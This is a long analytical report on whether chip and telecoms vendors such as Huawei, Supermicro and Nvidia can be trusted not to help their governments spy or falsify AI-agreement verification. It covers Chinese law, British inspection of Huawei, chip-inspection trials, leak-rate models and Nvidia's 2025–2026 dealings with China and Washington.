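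The easiest way for a company to help its government may be to warn it early about a flaw. Microsoft confirmed in 2013 that it told government agencies about some weaknesses in its software before releasing fixes, and said this gave them a head start on protecting themselves. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share information about cyber threats with the federal government, as ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* notes. That information can include security vulnerabilities. The act now runs until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

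The act limits how the government may use what it receives, and cheating on a treaty is not a permitted use. But the vendor would probably never find out about the misuse. It could report a flaw in its chips for good reasons and spend three months preparing a fix while its government used the flaw to read China's test questions.

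## Huawei: how governments answered a vendor's promise not to spy

In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecoms network equipment, made the reputation argument openly. Governments were deciding whether to let it build their 5G mobile networks, and the US government was warning its allies that the Chinese government could use the equipment to spy. The roles were the reverse of those in the chip example, since China was the home government and Western states had to decide how much a vendor's fear of losing customers should reassure them.

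### What Huawei promised

In January 2019 Ren Zhengfei, the former army engineer who founded Huawei, told foreign journalists that no government had ever asked him or the company for improper information, according to the transcript Huawei (2019) published. He said he would "certainly say no" if one did and would rather shut Huawei down than harm its customers. He named Apple as an example to learn from.

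A month later, Ren gave the commercial reason in Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei's Interview with BBC* (2019). He said backdoors would turn customers all over the world against the company, leaving it with no business and no way to repay its bank loans, a risk it "cannot take."

The two promises are inconsistent as a commercial argument. If exposure would destroy Huawei and refusing Beijing would mean closing it, the owners would certainly lose the company by refusing, but would lose it by helping only if someone found out. Owners who cared only about money would therefore help even if the chance of exposure were 90%. Ren's promise to close the company is believable only if he had some other motive, such as principle or pride, and no foreign government could check that.

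Ren also played down the sales at risk. When a reporter asked in January about losing a large part of the world market, he said it would not matter so much, because Huawei was not a public company and could "scale down a bit". The BBC asked what assurance he could offer if the Communist Party demanded access, and he said he could not answer because this had never happened.

In May 2019 Huawei's chairman, Liang Hua, told reporters in London that the company would sign "no-spy" agreements with governments, including Britain's (Sandle, Reuters, 2019). Churchill and Gan add that Huawei was prepared to write the pledge into its government contracts. A government that caught Huawei breaking such a contract could claim damages, so the offer slightly raised the cost of being caught. But it did not make Huawei more likely to be caught, and a contract with Britain could not release the company from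 its duties under Chinese law.

### What Chinese law could require

Much of the argument was about the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017). Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help, though neither article mentions backdoors.

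Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and filed it with the American communications regulator in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, compared its claims with other lawyers' replies. Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor, that intelligence officers may not force a company to act against its legitimate interests, and that the law does not apply to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. The London firm Clifford Chance reviewed the opinion and called it sound, but noted that the firm was not authorised to advise on Chinese law.

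Lester Ross, an American lawyer in Beijing, called the point about backdoors "disingenuous" because it avoided the question of how Huawei must cooperate. Wang Congwei, of a Beijing firm, said the company could not refuse. Paul Haswell, in Hong Kong, thought the debate about foreign subsidiaries was irrelevant because anyone who refused the Chinese state would suffer for it, regardless of the law. A partner at another Chinese firm, who asked not to be named, knew of no company that had fought such a request and no procedure for doing so.

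Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questions whether the opinion was independent. One of the opinion's authors belonged to the Communist Party, and Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the party risk losing their licences or going to prison. A lawyer in that position could hardly have published the opposite conclusion, so foreign governments should not have given the opinion much weight.

Scholars outside China also disagreed. The blog post *Huawei* sets out the objections of Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law who considers China "a Leninist state that does not recognize any limits to government power", and notes that Jacques deLisle, another American specialist, largely supports Huawei's reading. No court has settled the question. The claim about foreign subsidiaries is now a poor guide to Beijing's general attitude, since China Kennisnetwerk (2026) describes newer Chinese laws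 that explicitly cover organisations and people abroad.

### Britain tries inspection

Britain had already tried to check Huawei's products rather than rely on the company's word. In 2010 Huawei agreed to set up a laboratory where its own employees would help GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, examine its products, according to Fortune (2019). The laboratory is in Banbury and belongs to Huawei's British subsidiary, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2020). GCHQ's cyber security arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), directs the laboratory's work. From 2014 a board of officials, phone company representatives and Huawei executives reported on it every year.

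The inspectors had far better access than most customers get. They could read Huawei's source code, the human-readable form of its software, and test the equipment itself. But for years they could not confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for turning source code into running software was so disorderly that the result was hard to reproduce.

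In March 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering (Skadden, 2019). One product contained 70 full copies of four versions of the same encryption library, some long out of date. The board did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks, Li and Soo reported. The next year's report described a vulnerability "of national significance", which Huawei fixed before anyone exploited it, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. A later report found "no overall improvement" over three years, according to Total Telecom.

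The centre made flaws much more likely to be found, but it did less to show whether any were deliberate, because a deliberate flaw would have been hard to tell from so many accidental ones. A hostile intelligence service also does not need a vendor to plant a flaw if the product already has many it can exploit.

### Deciding without proof

Australia acted first, warning phone companies in August 2018 that they might be unable to protect a 5G network if they used suppliers likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". The announcement named no company and alleged no misconduct, but Huawei said Australia had banned it.

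Simeon Gilding, a former senior official at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's codebreaking agency, explained the reasoning in 2020. He and his colleagues had asked what they could do to another country's network if they had Beijing's legal powers over the supplier. They concluded that they could do a great deal without anyone knowing. If they were found out, they could plausibly deny it, and the customer would have spent too much on the equipment to replace it. They therefore expected both p and L in the vendor's calculation to be low.

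In June 2020, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped phone companies from spending certain federal subsidies on Huawei equipment. Its order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), distinguishes between ruling on past conduct, which requires proof of specific facts, and making "predictive judgments" about risk, which can rest on much looser evidence. The FCC made a predictive judgment. It found that Huawei would probably fail if it resisted the Chinese government, because China has no independent courts, and that Chinese intelligence could recruit technicians without involving the company's leaders. It also pointed out that Google was able to close its Chinese search engine when censors put pressure on it, an option that a company headquartered in China probably does not have.

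The FCC did cite some alleged misconduct. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. If the report is right, Huawei was helping its customers spy on outsiders. The technicians could have hacked a Ugandan opposition politician without breaking Ren's promise never to harm his customers. A chip vendor's promise to its customers would likewise not protect China.

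The FCC's order also discussed flaws that Vodafone had found in Huawei equipment from 2011. Press reports called them backdoors, but Vodafone found no evidence that anyone had used them. In December 2021 Bloomberg published a more serious allegation from former national security officials, that Chinese spies, helped by technicians they had recruited, had got into an Australian phone network in 2012 through a Huawei software update containing malicious code. Huawei denied it, and no government has published the evidence. The FCC also held classified information that it said supported its decision, so the public record may understate what officials knew.

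Britain took longer to ban Huawei and gave a different reason. In January 2020 it barred the company from the most sensitive parts of its networks and capped its share of the rest at 35%. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that Britain could manage the risk within those limits, although it knew China could order Huawei to act against British interests. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC then concluded it could no longer vouch for Huawei's future products, because the company would have to redesign them around unfamiliar components. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered phone companies to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

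British ministers were also under heavy pressure from Washington and their own party, so the technical reason may not have been their only one. But they had not caught Huawei spying, and Chinese law had not changed between January and July.

The European Union left the choice to its members. In guidelines issued in 2020, it told them to consider how likely a supplier was to face interference from a foreign government. By June of that year no member had imposed an outright ban, according to the FCC. Andrus Ansip, then a vice-president of the European Commission, had argued in 2019 that waiting for firm proof of spying would mean acting too late, according to a news report in the University of Hong Kong's *National Intelligence Law (China)*. In January 2026 the Commission proposed making restrictions compulsory. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove key equipment once the EU had listed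 its maker as a high-risk supplier. The European Parliament and the member governments must agree to the proposal before it takes effect. Huawei objected that the proposal would exclude companies based on their country of origin, without factual evidence against them.

### What the exclusions cost Huawei

Huawei's sales did collapse, but mostly for another reason. In May 2019 the United States cut the company off from American software and components, as TechCentral reported, and the 2020 rules extended the restrictions to foreign factories using American technology. Huawei's annual reports give these revenues, in billions of yuan:

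| Year | Total | Sales to phone companies | Phones and other consumer products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | 294 | 349 |
| 2019 | 859 | 297 | 467 |
| 2020 | 891 | 303 | 483 |
| 2021 | 637 | 282 | 243 |
| 2022 | 642 | 284 | 214 |

Consumer products accounted for about 94% of the fall in Huawei's revenue in 2021. Huawei could no longer get the best chips for its phones or load Google's apps onto new models, and it had sold its cheaper brand, Honor, so that Honor could escape the sanctions. Sales to phone network operators, the business that depended on governments' trust, fell by only 7%. By 2024 total revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan.

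The 7% probably understates the damage from distrust, because China's own phone companies were buying 5G equipment on a huge scale. Huawei's revenue outside China fell 29%, from 349 billion yuan in 2018 to 247 billion in 2024. That drop includes lost phone sales, so the damage from distrust is impossible to isolate. The damage was serious, but much smaller than the total loss of business Ren had predicted for a company caught installing backdoors.

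Huawei also lost the Australian and British 5G markets without any public proof that it had helped Beijing spy, and it cannot lose them again. Governments that exclude a vendor for what it could be forced to do protect their own networks, but they also give up part of the threat of lost sales that is supposed to deter the vendor from helping its government cheat.

### Protectionism, and the customers who stayed

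Huawei and the Chinese government saw the exclusions as protectionism. President Trump gave that view some support in May 2019 when he suggested that Huawei could be part of a trade deal, since it would be odd to bargain over a danger as grave as his officials claimed. Ren proposed that the United States opposed Huawei because European networks built by the company would shut out American spies. Huawei also objected that the FCC had singled out two Chinese companies and ignored others in a similar position, and the FCC answered that it could deal with one threat at a time.

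Commercial rivalry probably helped the American campaign against Huawei. Williams (2020), in *Beyond Huawei and TikTok*, describes Washington's concerns about Chinese technology companies as hard to reduce to distinct security risks. But protectionism is a poor explanation for Australia's decision, because Australia had no large equipment maker to protect and its phone companies lost a cheap supplier. The main beneficiaries in mobile equipment were Ericsson and Nokia, which are Swedish and Finnish, so the charge of protectionism is more plausible against the European Union than against the United States.

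Many other countries kept buying from Huawei. Its 5G technology was the most advanced and the cheapest in 2019, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2019), and phone companies across the Middle East, Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia continued to install it. The research firm Dell'Oro has put Huawei's share of the world telecoms equipment market at roughly 30% both before and after the exclusions. In 2025 it emerged that Spain, a NATO member, was using Huawei equipment to store recordings from court-approved wiretaps.

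Some of these buyers may have believed Ren's promise, but a government that does not expect Beijing to spy on it, or does not much mind, can buy the cheaper network without believing him. The governments that excluded Huawei mostly saw China as a likely adversary, so their position is closest to that of a rival state in an AI agreement. They gave Huawei's commercial incentives very little weight, even though they were customers who could withdraw their business.

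## Supermicro and chip inspection trials: whether a rival would find out

The Australian officials who assessed Huawei thought that a government could exploit its supplier's equipment without anyone knowing. If that is also true of AI chips, reputation will deter few vendors, because a vendor refuses only when the expected loss from exposure outweighs its government's offers and threats. China might learn of an American vendor's complicity by examining the chips or from an insider, but it would still have to convince other buyers that the vendor had acted deliberately.

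### What a microscope can find

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a trial of chip inspection that Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues published in 2023. They had four chips, one from each of the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations, of which 28 is the newest, and the original design files for each chip. The researchers could not tamper with finished chips, so one of them altered the design files in 40 places. The others then looked for mismatches between the chips and the files without knowing what had changed or where.

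They stripped each chip down to its lowest layers and took several thousand pictures with an electron microscope. Software compared the pictures with the design, one standard cell at a time. A standard cell is a small ready-made block that carries out a logical operation.

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a row of cells. The software also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. Puschner rightly called that a very good rate, but about 93% of the alarms were false. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms for people to check. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and is several generations newer than the 28-nanometre chip.

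Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalyzed the same pictures by comparing the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots, instead of whole images. They averaged up to 50 examples of each type of cell to remove dirt and blur. They missed none of the original changes and had fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

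They also considered what would happen if someone deliberately chose changes that were hard to see. Some pairs of cells do different jobs but look the same in the pictures. By the researchers' measure, the 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs, the 40- and 90-nanometre chips had one each, and the 65-nanometre chip had none. Better microscopes might distinguish some of these pairs, but Dorschel and colleagues conclude that the problem is largely in the cells themselves. They recommend that designers of sensitive chips avoid the lookalike cells, which they expect would have little effect on size or speed. China could ask for this in an agreement, but the vendor would have to cooperate.

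### How many chips to check

This kind of inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can only examine a sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international inspectors review the design and then check a small number of randomly selected chips against it.

Inspecting a small sample of chips can be enough to detect tampering. Suppose 1% of the chips in a large data centre are altered and an inspection never misses an alteration. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Inspectors would therefore have about a 95% chance of catching at least one altered chip, however many chips the data centre has. Inspecting 300 chips would destroy $9 million worth of hardware at $30,000 each, the price implied by Baker and colleagues' estimate for replacing H100s. Two governments serious about an agreement could easily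 afford that.

Random inspection errors hardly reduce the chance of catching an altered chip. If inspectors recognise each altered chip 92.5% of the time, the success rate in the Bochum trial, they still have about a 94% chance of catching at least one. But the misses may not be random. If the alteration uses two cells that look the same, inspectors could miss it even if they examine every chip in the building.

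Inspectors also need a larger sample when fewer chips are altered. If one chip in 1,000 is altered, they need about 3,000 samples for the same 95% chance. But a government that wants one false test result may need to alter only one machine. If a single chip out of 100,000 is altered, the inspectors have to destroy 95,000 of them, at a cost of $2.85 billion.

Time is another constraint, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies at once, each down to a different layer, or looking only at the part of the chip that handles security. Examining one layer per copy saves time but requires a much larger sample. If an alteration shows in only one of 100 layers and inspectors examine one layer of each chip, they need 30,000 chips rather than 300 for a 95% chance of finding it. Inspecting only the security component seems more practical, provided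 the alteration isn't elsewhere on the chip.

### When the vendor is the suspect

The Bochum trial compared chips with their design to detect changes made by a dishonest factory. Dorschel and colleagues explicitly assume that the design contains no backdoor when it leaves the designer. That assumption is reasonable for a company that sends its designs to a foreign manufacturer, but China's main worry is the designer. If Nvidia put a weakness into the design, every chip would contain it and still match the design, and no clean chip would exist for comparison.

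China would then have to find the weakness by studying the chip's design, if Nvidia agreed to disclose the design. Baker and colleagues propose testing disclosed designs for vulnerabilities. For narrow parts of a design, they also propose formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the part does what its specification requires. They describe formal verification as laborious and hard to apply to complex hardware. Researchers elsewhere could also keep looking for the weakness for years as their tools improved.

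Examining a chip under a microscope would not reveal misuse of the signing key. The vendor could sign a report for a test that never took place even if every chip in the data centre were genuine and unaltered. Baker and colleagues recognise that a designer could abuse its authority to sign firmware, and they propose revoking the key in response. But someone has to discover the abuse first, and on Nvidia's current system China would rely on Nvidia's own service to learn which certificates were no longer valid.

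China would at least keep a copy of the false report. If the model later showed abilities that the test should have revealed, the report would be evidence that something had gone wrong. It would not prove that the vendor had lied, because a model can do badly on a test for innocent reasons, and the developer could have retrained it afterwards.

### Whether an insider would talk

Someone at the vendor would know about the deception, so it might come out even if no inspector could detect it. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to calculate how long groups can keep secrets. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would have involved too many people to stay secret, but his formula works for any group.

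Let q be the chance that one insider gives the secret away in a year, whether on purpose or by accident. If N people know, the chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant rate of leaks, so that over t years

**chance of a leak = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − q)^N])**

To estimate q, he used three secrets that came out: the NSA's PRISM programme, the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. For each, he assumed that the secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the lowest q consistent with that. Recalculating from his figures gives the same rates. The last column applies each rate to a group of 50 insiders at a chip vendor over ten years.

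| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year | Chance that 50 insiders leak within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 | 0.2% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 | 0.2% |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 | 11.5% |

Even an 11.5% chance of exposure would not deter the hypothetical vendor with $48 billion of sales at risk, which refuses only if the chance is above about 21%. The chance of a leak within ten years would reach that level if about 100 people knew, assuming the FBI laboratory's leak rate, or nearly 6,000, assuming the PRISM rate.

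A weakness in a chip's design might well involve 50 people, including engineers, managers and officials, but a false signature could involve far fewer. If only five people knew, the chance of a leak over ten years would be between 0.02% and 1.2%. Even if exposure meant losing all its foreign customers for good, the vendor would refuse only if the chance of exposure were above 1.3%, so a 1.2% chance would give it little reason to refuse.

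### How far to trust the leak model

Within days of the model's publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that its formula gives nonsense when the number of insiders changes over time. In some of the graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out fell over the years. Grimes (2016) fixed the formula in *Correction*. The error does not affect a group of constant size, like the 50 insiders here. A criticism that is harder to answer came from another reader in the same discussion, who objected that nobody could derive a general rate from three cases when the rate in one is more than 50 times as high as in the others.

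Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, raises several more objections. All three secrets in the sample came out, and secrets that stay hidden can't be counted, so the sample probably makes secrets look harder to keep than they are. The counts of insiders are also far too high. The figure for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the programme.

These two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions. Grimes chose high counts of insiders because they produce low leak rates per person, which favours the people keeping the secret. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, the rate per person would be 100 times as high, and a secret shared by 50 insiders would have an 18% chance of leaking within ten years rather than 0.2%. The model therefore can't show whether the risk is negligible or almost high enough to deter the vendor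 in the example.

Hagen also cites the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, who noticed that most of the people who revealed these secrets had not taken part in them. Frederic Whitehurst exposed other people's misconduct at the FBI laboratory, and Snowden came across programmes he had not helped to plan. A vendor would therefore have to worry about any employee who might find the evidence, such as an engineer who notices an unexplained entry in a signing key's records. A careful vendor would let few people see those records.

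The strongest objection to the reputation argument is that a leak may change nothing. Grimes assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret. But Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm before Snowden. Hagen argues that Snowden succeeded because he brought proof. Crypto AG similarly survived Bühler's accusations for more than two decades. An engineer who said, without proof, that her employer had signed a false report for Washington might get only a few days of news coverage and a denial.

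### Showing that a flaw was deliberate

Even if researchers find a serious weakness in a chip, the vendor can call it a mistake, and mistakes are very common. Programmers have examined the Linux operating system for decades, yet Baker and colleagues note that people found more than 1,000 security vulnerabilities in it in recent years alone. A competent saboteur would choose a weakness that resembled one of these.

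Suppose one serious chip flaw in 100 is deliberate, and that 80% of deliberate flaws but only 10% of innocent ones look suspiciously convenient for a spy. Among 10,000 serious flaws, 80 deliberate ones and 990 innocent ones would look suspicious. If researchers find a suspicious flaw, the chance that it is deliberate is therefore only about 7.5%. A Chinese analyst who already distrusted the vendor would start from a much higher figure than 1% and might be convinced that the flaw was deliberate. A bank in Frankfurt that started from 1% would probably install the fix and keep using the chips.

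An accuser usually needs documents or witnesses from inside to prove intent, and with Dual EC these appeared six years after the first suspicions. The chances of finding a flaw and of hearing from an insider therefore matter most together. If an insider says where a weakness is, researchers can check the claim, and their confirmation makes it much harder to dismiss her as a disgruntled employee.

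An insider who reveals a false signature can't point to anything in the hardware, as she could with a weakness in the chip, so she would need internal records or messages to prove it. The vendor could also plausibly say that a thief had used its key, since hackers stole two of Nvidia's software-signing certificates in 2022 and criminals then used them to make malware look genuine. A false signature is therefore the form of help that Washington could most easily keep secret and the vendor could most easily deny.

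### Supermicro: punishment without proof

Buyers and investors sometimes react to an accusation before it is proved. On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on motherboards (main circuit boards) that Chinese factories made for Supermicro, a California server company. Reuters' *Apple, Amazon deny Bloomberg report on Chinese hardware attack* (2018) says the magazine cited 17 unnamed sources from business and intelligence agencies. According to the magazine, about 30 companies and several US government agencies had used the equipment, and the chips would give Beijing secret access to their networks.

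Apple and Amazon, which the magazine named as affected customers, denied the story. Supermicro (2018) said it had never found a malicious chip and that no customer had told it of one. Techdirt's *Apple Demands Retraction Of Bloomberg's Big 'Chip Infiltration' Story* (2018) describes the denials by Apple and Amazon as far stronger than the carefully worded responses companies often give to such stories. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies. In December 2018, Supermicro announced that an outside firm had tested its motherboards and found no malicious chips.

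Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer version in 2021. In the eight years since the first report, nobody has publicly shown one of the chips. This counts against the story more than it would if the alleged weakness were inside a processor, because a customer could photograph an extra component on a circuit board. If the spies had altered even 1% of the boards, a few hundred random checks would very probably have found one. If they had chosen only a handful of targets, the lack of a chip would be less surprising, though it's still odd that none of the supposed victims has shown one.

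Investors had reacted long before anyone could test a motherboard. Supermicro's shares fell by as much as 60% during the day and closed 41% lower, at $12.60 (Vanian, 2018, *Stock in Server Company Super Micro Cratered After Report Alleging Chinese Hacking*). The 41% one-day loss was larger than the average 38% that American companies lost when their false accounts came to light, even though Bloomberg had not accused Supermicro of helping the spies.

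A healthy company's shares would probably have fallen less. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Supermicro's shares that August because the company was late with its accounts, so investors were already nervous and the shares were harder to sell. Customers reacted much less than investors. According to Supermicro's annual accounts, its sales rose by about 4% in the financial year that included the report, to $3.5 billion, and fell by about 5% the year after.

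The damage also spread to companies the report had not accused. Shares in the Chinese computer maker Lenovo and some of Apple's suppliers fell, although the report was not about phones or Lenovo's products. Fortune (2018) suggests that investors were worried because Lenovo is Chinese and Apple makes its devices in China. Cisco's customers appear to have worried about American equipment for a similar reason in 2013.

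### What false accusations do to the deterrent

Honesty protects a vendor less if an unproven accusation can drive away its customers. If the vendor with $48 billion at risk has a 15% chance of that loss even when it refuses to help its government, it will refuse only when helping raises the chance above about 36%, rather than 21%. None of the leak rates above comes near 36% for a group of 50.

An American chip vendor has reason to expect some risk of being falsely accused, particularly since Chinese officials publicly raised the possibility of backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. How much false accusations weaken the deterrent depends on whether buyers outside China believe them. If those buyers ignore everything Beijing says, its accusations won't damage a vendor's reputation with them, even when the accusations are true.

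An honest vendor would want to be able to prove its innocence. Supermicro could at least hand over its motherboards for testing. A chip vendor accused of altering its chips could do the same, and one accused of building in a weakness could open its design to reviewers. If China accused the vendor of signing a false report, its best evidence would be a complete record of how it had used the signing key. China would have to trust the vendor's own copy of that record unless the vendor had arranged beforehand for someone else to keep it.

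## Nvidia in 2025 and 2026: between Chinese suspicion and American demands

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a less powerful AI chip designed for China to comply with American export limits. Nvidia is the vendor China would most likely have to trust in an AI agreement. Over the next 16 months, both governments pressed it hard. Nvidia denied the Chinese accusation but still lost nearly all its sales of AI chips in China. By December 2026, it had agreed to much of what the American government wanted.

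### The H20 accusation

In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator gave two grounds: American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips already contained mature technology for locating them and shutting them down remotely. The regulator cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data, and told Nvidia to submit documents. It did not name the experts or describe a flaw, and it has published no proof of a backdoor.

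The first ground was accurate but concerned a proposal, the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton had introduced that May. The bill had not led to a tracking feature in any chip.

The second ground also had some basis in fact. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how researchers had located H100s using the chips' ability to prove their identity cryptographically. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen could not appear to be in southern Malaysia, about 2,600 kilometres away, because its reply to a server there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

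This works only if someone sets up the servers and the chip's operator lets the chip respond, so it is not a backdoor. But it uses the same kind of signature as attestation. If Chinese officials regard a chip's ability to prove its identity as a threat, they will find it hard to accept test results that depend on that ability.

Nvidia replied within days in "No Backdoors", denying the accusation and arguing that a hidden control would harm the United States. Its GPUs run hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and supercomputers, many of them American, and Nvidia said a built-in weakness would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Like Juniper's case, this gives Washington a good reason not to ask for a flaw in every chip. But a false signature for one machine would not make American hospitals less secure.

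The effect of Chinese suspicion on H20 sales is hard to separate from the effects of other events in 2025. Washington imposed a licence requirement in April, which Nvidia expected to cost it up to $5.5 billion in write-downs. In July the company said it would resume sales because the government had promised licences. According to Nvidia's quarterly accounts, H20 sales were $4.6 billion in the quarter to April, and the company sold none to Chinese customers in the next quarter. In the quarter to October, when it had some licences, sales were about $50 million. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

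The American ban does not fully explain that last figure. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. The officials may have believed the accusation or wanted to help domestic suppliers, as they probably did when they dropped Cisco from their purchasing list. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that Beijing had already used American export controls to justify large investments in domestic chip companies. In either case, Nvidia lost the business although no one had shown that it had done anything wrong.

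### How much China could still take away

China was once a large part of Nvidia's business. The company's annual accounts give these figures, which include Hong Kong and go by where Nvidia sent the bill:

| Financial year ending in January | Total revenue | Revenue from China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26.9bn | $7.1bn | 26% |
| 2023 | $27.0bn | $5.8bn | 21% |
| 2024 | $60.9bn | $10.3bn | 17% |
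| 2025 | $130.5bn | $17.1bn | 13% |

Chinese customers' spending more than doubled between the first and last of these years, but other customers' spending grew much faster. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion. It forecast $108 billion for the following quarter, assuming no data-centre sales to China, and took in $115.8 billion, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). It then forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, again assuming no sales of AI computing hardware to China.

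If Nvidia expects to sell nothing in China, all it can lose there is the chance of returning. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. If Nvidia won half of that and kept 56% of the revenue as profit, its net margin in the quarter to October 2026, it would earn $14 billion a year. A 20% chance of getting back in would then be worth $2.8 billion a year, about 1% of its current annual profit. A Chinese threat to withhold that would hardly influence a company facing serious pressure from Washington.

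Washington briefly reopened the market. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that by 11 May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would bring in about $26 billion, as much as Nvidia now earns in three weeks.

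None of them had shipped by May. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks* reports that Nvidia's Kress said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China.

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips despite their regulator's suspicions. They lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Others turned to smugglers. American prosecutors say people linked to Supermicro helped divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China, using false paperwork and empty server cases to fool inspectors.

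Nvidia depends on Chinese demand more than its forecasts suggest, because some of that demand comes through customers in South-East Asia. Beijing could in principle punish the company by telling Chinese firms to stop renting its chips abroad, but that would hurt those firms more than Nvidia as long as other buyers were waiting for the chips. The American government was also trying to stop the rentals.

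### Customers with nowhere else to go

If China can do little to Nvidia directly, the deterrent depends on buyers elsewhere. "Hyperscale" customers, the companies with the largest data centres, provided more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 ($60.1 billion of $107.6 billion), according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The biggest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are American. They would probably not abandon a supplier for helping Washington deceive Beijing, and they are also subject to American law.

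Nvidia's profit for the quarter was $65.3 billion, or about $261 billion a year at that rate. If slightly under a third of that comes from abroad, Nvidia's foreign profit is about the same as the hypothetical vendor's $80 billion.

Foreign buyers would have few alternatives to Nvidia. AMD, the closest competitor, is American, and so are Google and Amazon, which design AI chips for their own clouds. Huawei makes AI chips outside Washington's control, but in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using them anywhere in the world could breach American export rules. A buyer in Brazil or Indonesia that switched to Huawei would also have to worry about the Chinese government instead of the American one.

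CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects a bigger shift than this. It argues that buyers who associate American chips with built-in enforcement will look for more neutral suppliers, perhaps in France, Germany, the Netherlands or Israel. It draws a parallel with Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which cancelled or reconsidered purchases of the American F-35 fighter partly because they feared American control of its software.

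The parallel is reasonable, but those countries could buy another fighter. No European or Israeli company sells data-centre AI chips on anything like Nvidia's scale, and developing a competitor would take years. A loss that far in the future deters much less.

Nvidia's growth supports the same conclusion. Its quarterly revenue more than doubled in the year after China's accusation became world news. Buyers outside China may have disbelieved the regulator, so this doesn't show how they would respond to proof. But they also kept buying as Nvidia began to track their chips openly.

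### Washington's hold on Nvidia

The American government can cost Nvidia billions of dollars by ordinary administrative means. It imposed the H20 licence requirement in April 2025 by notifying the company. Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge as a result, for just one product in one country. That is more than half of the $10 billion that the vendor in the earlier example loses by refusing.

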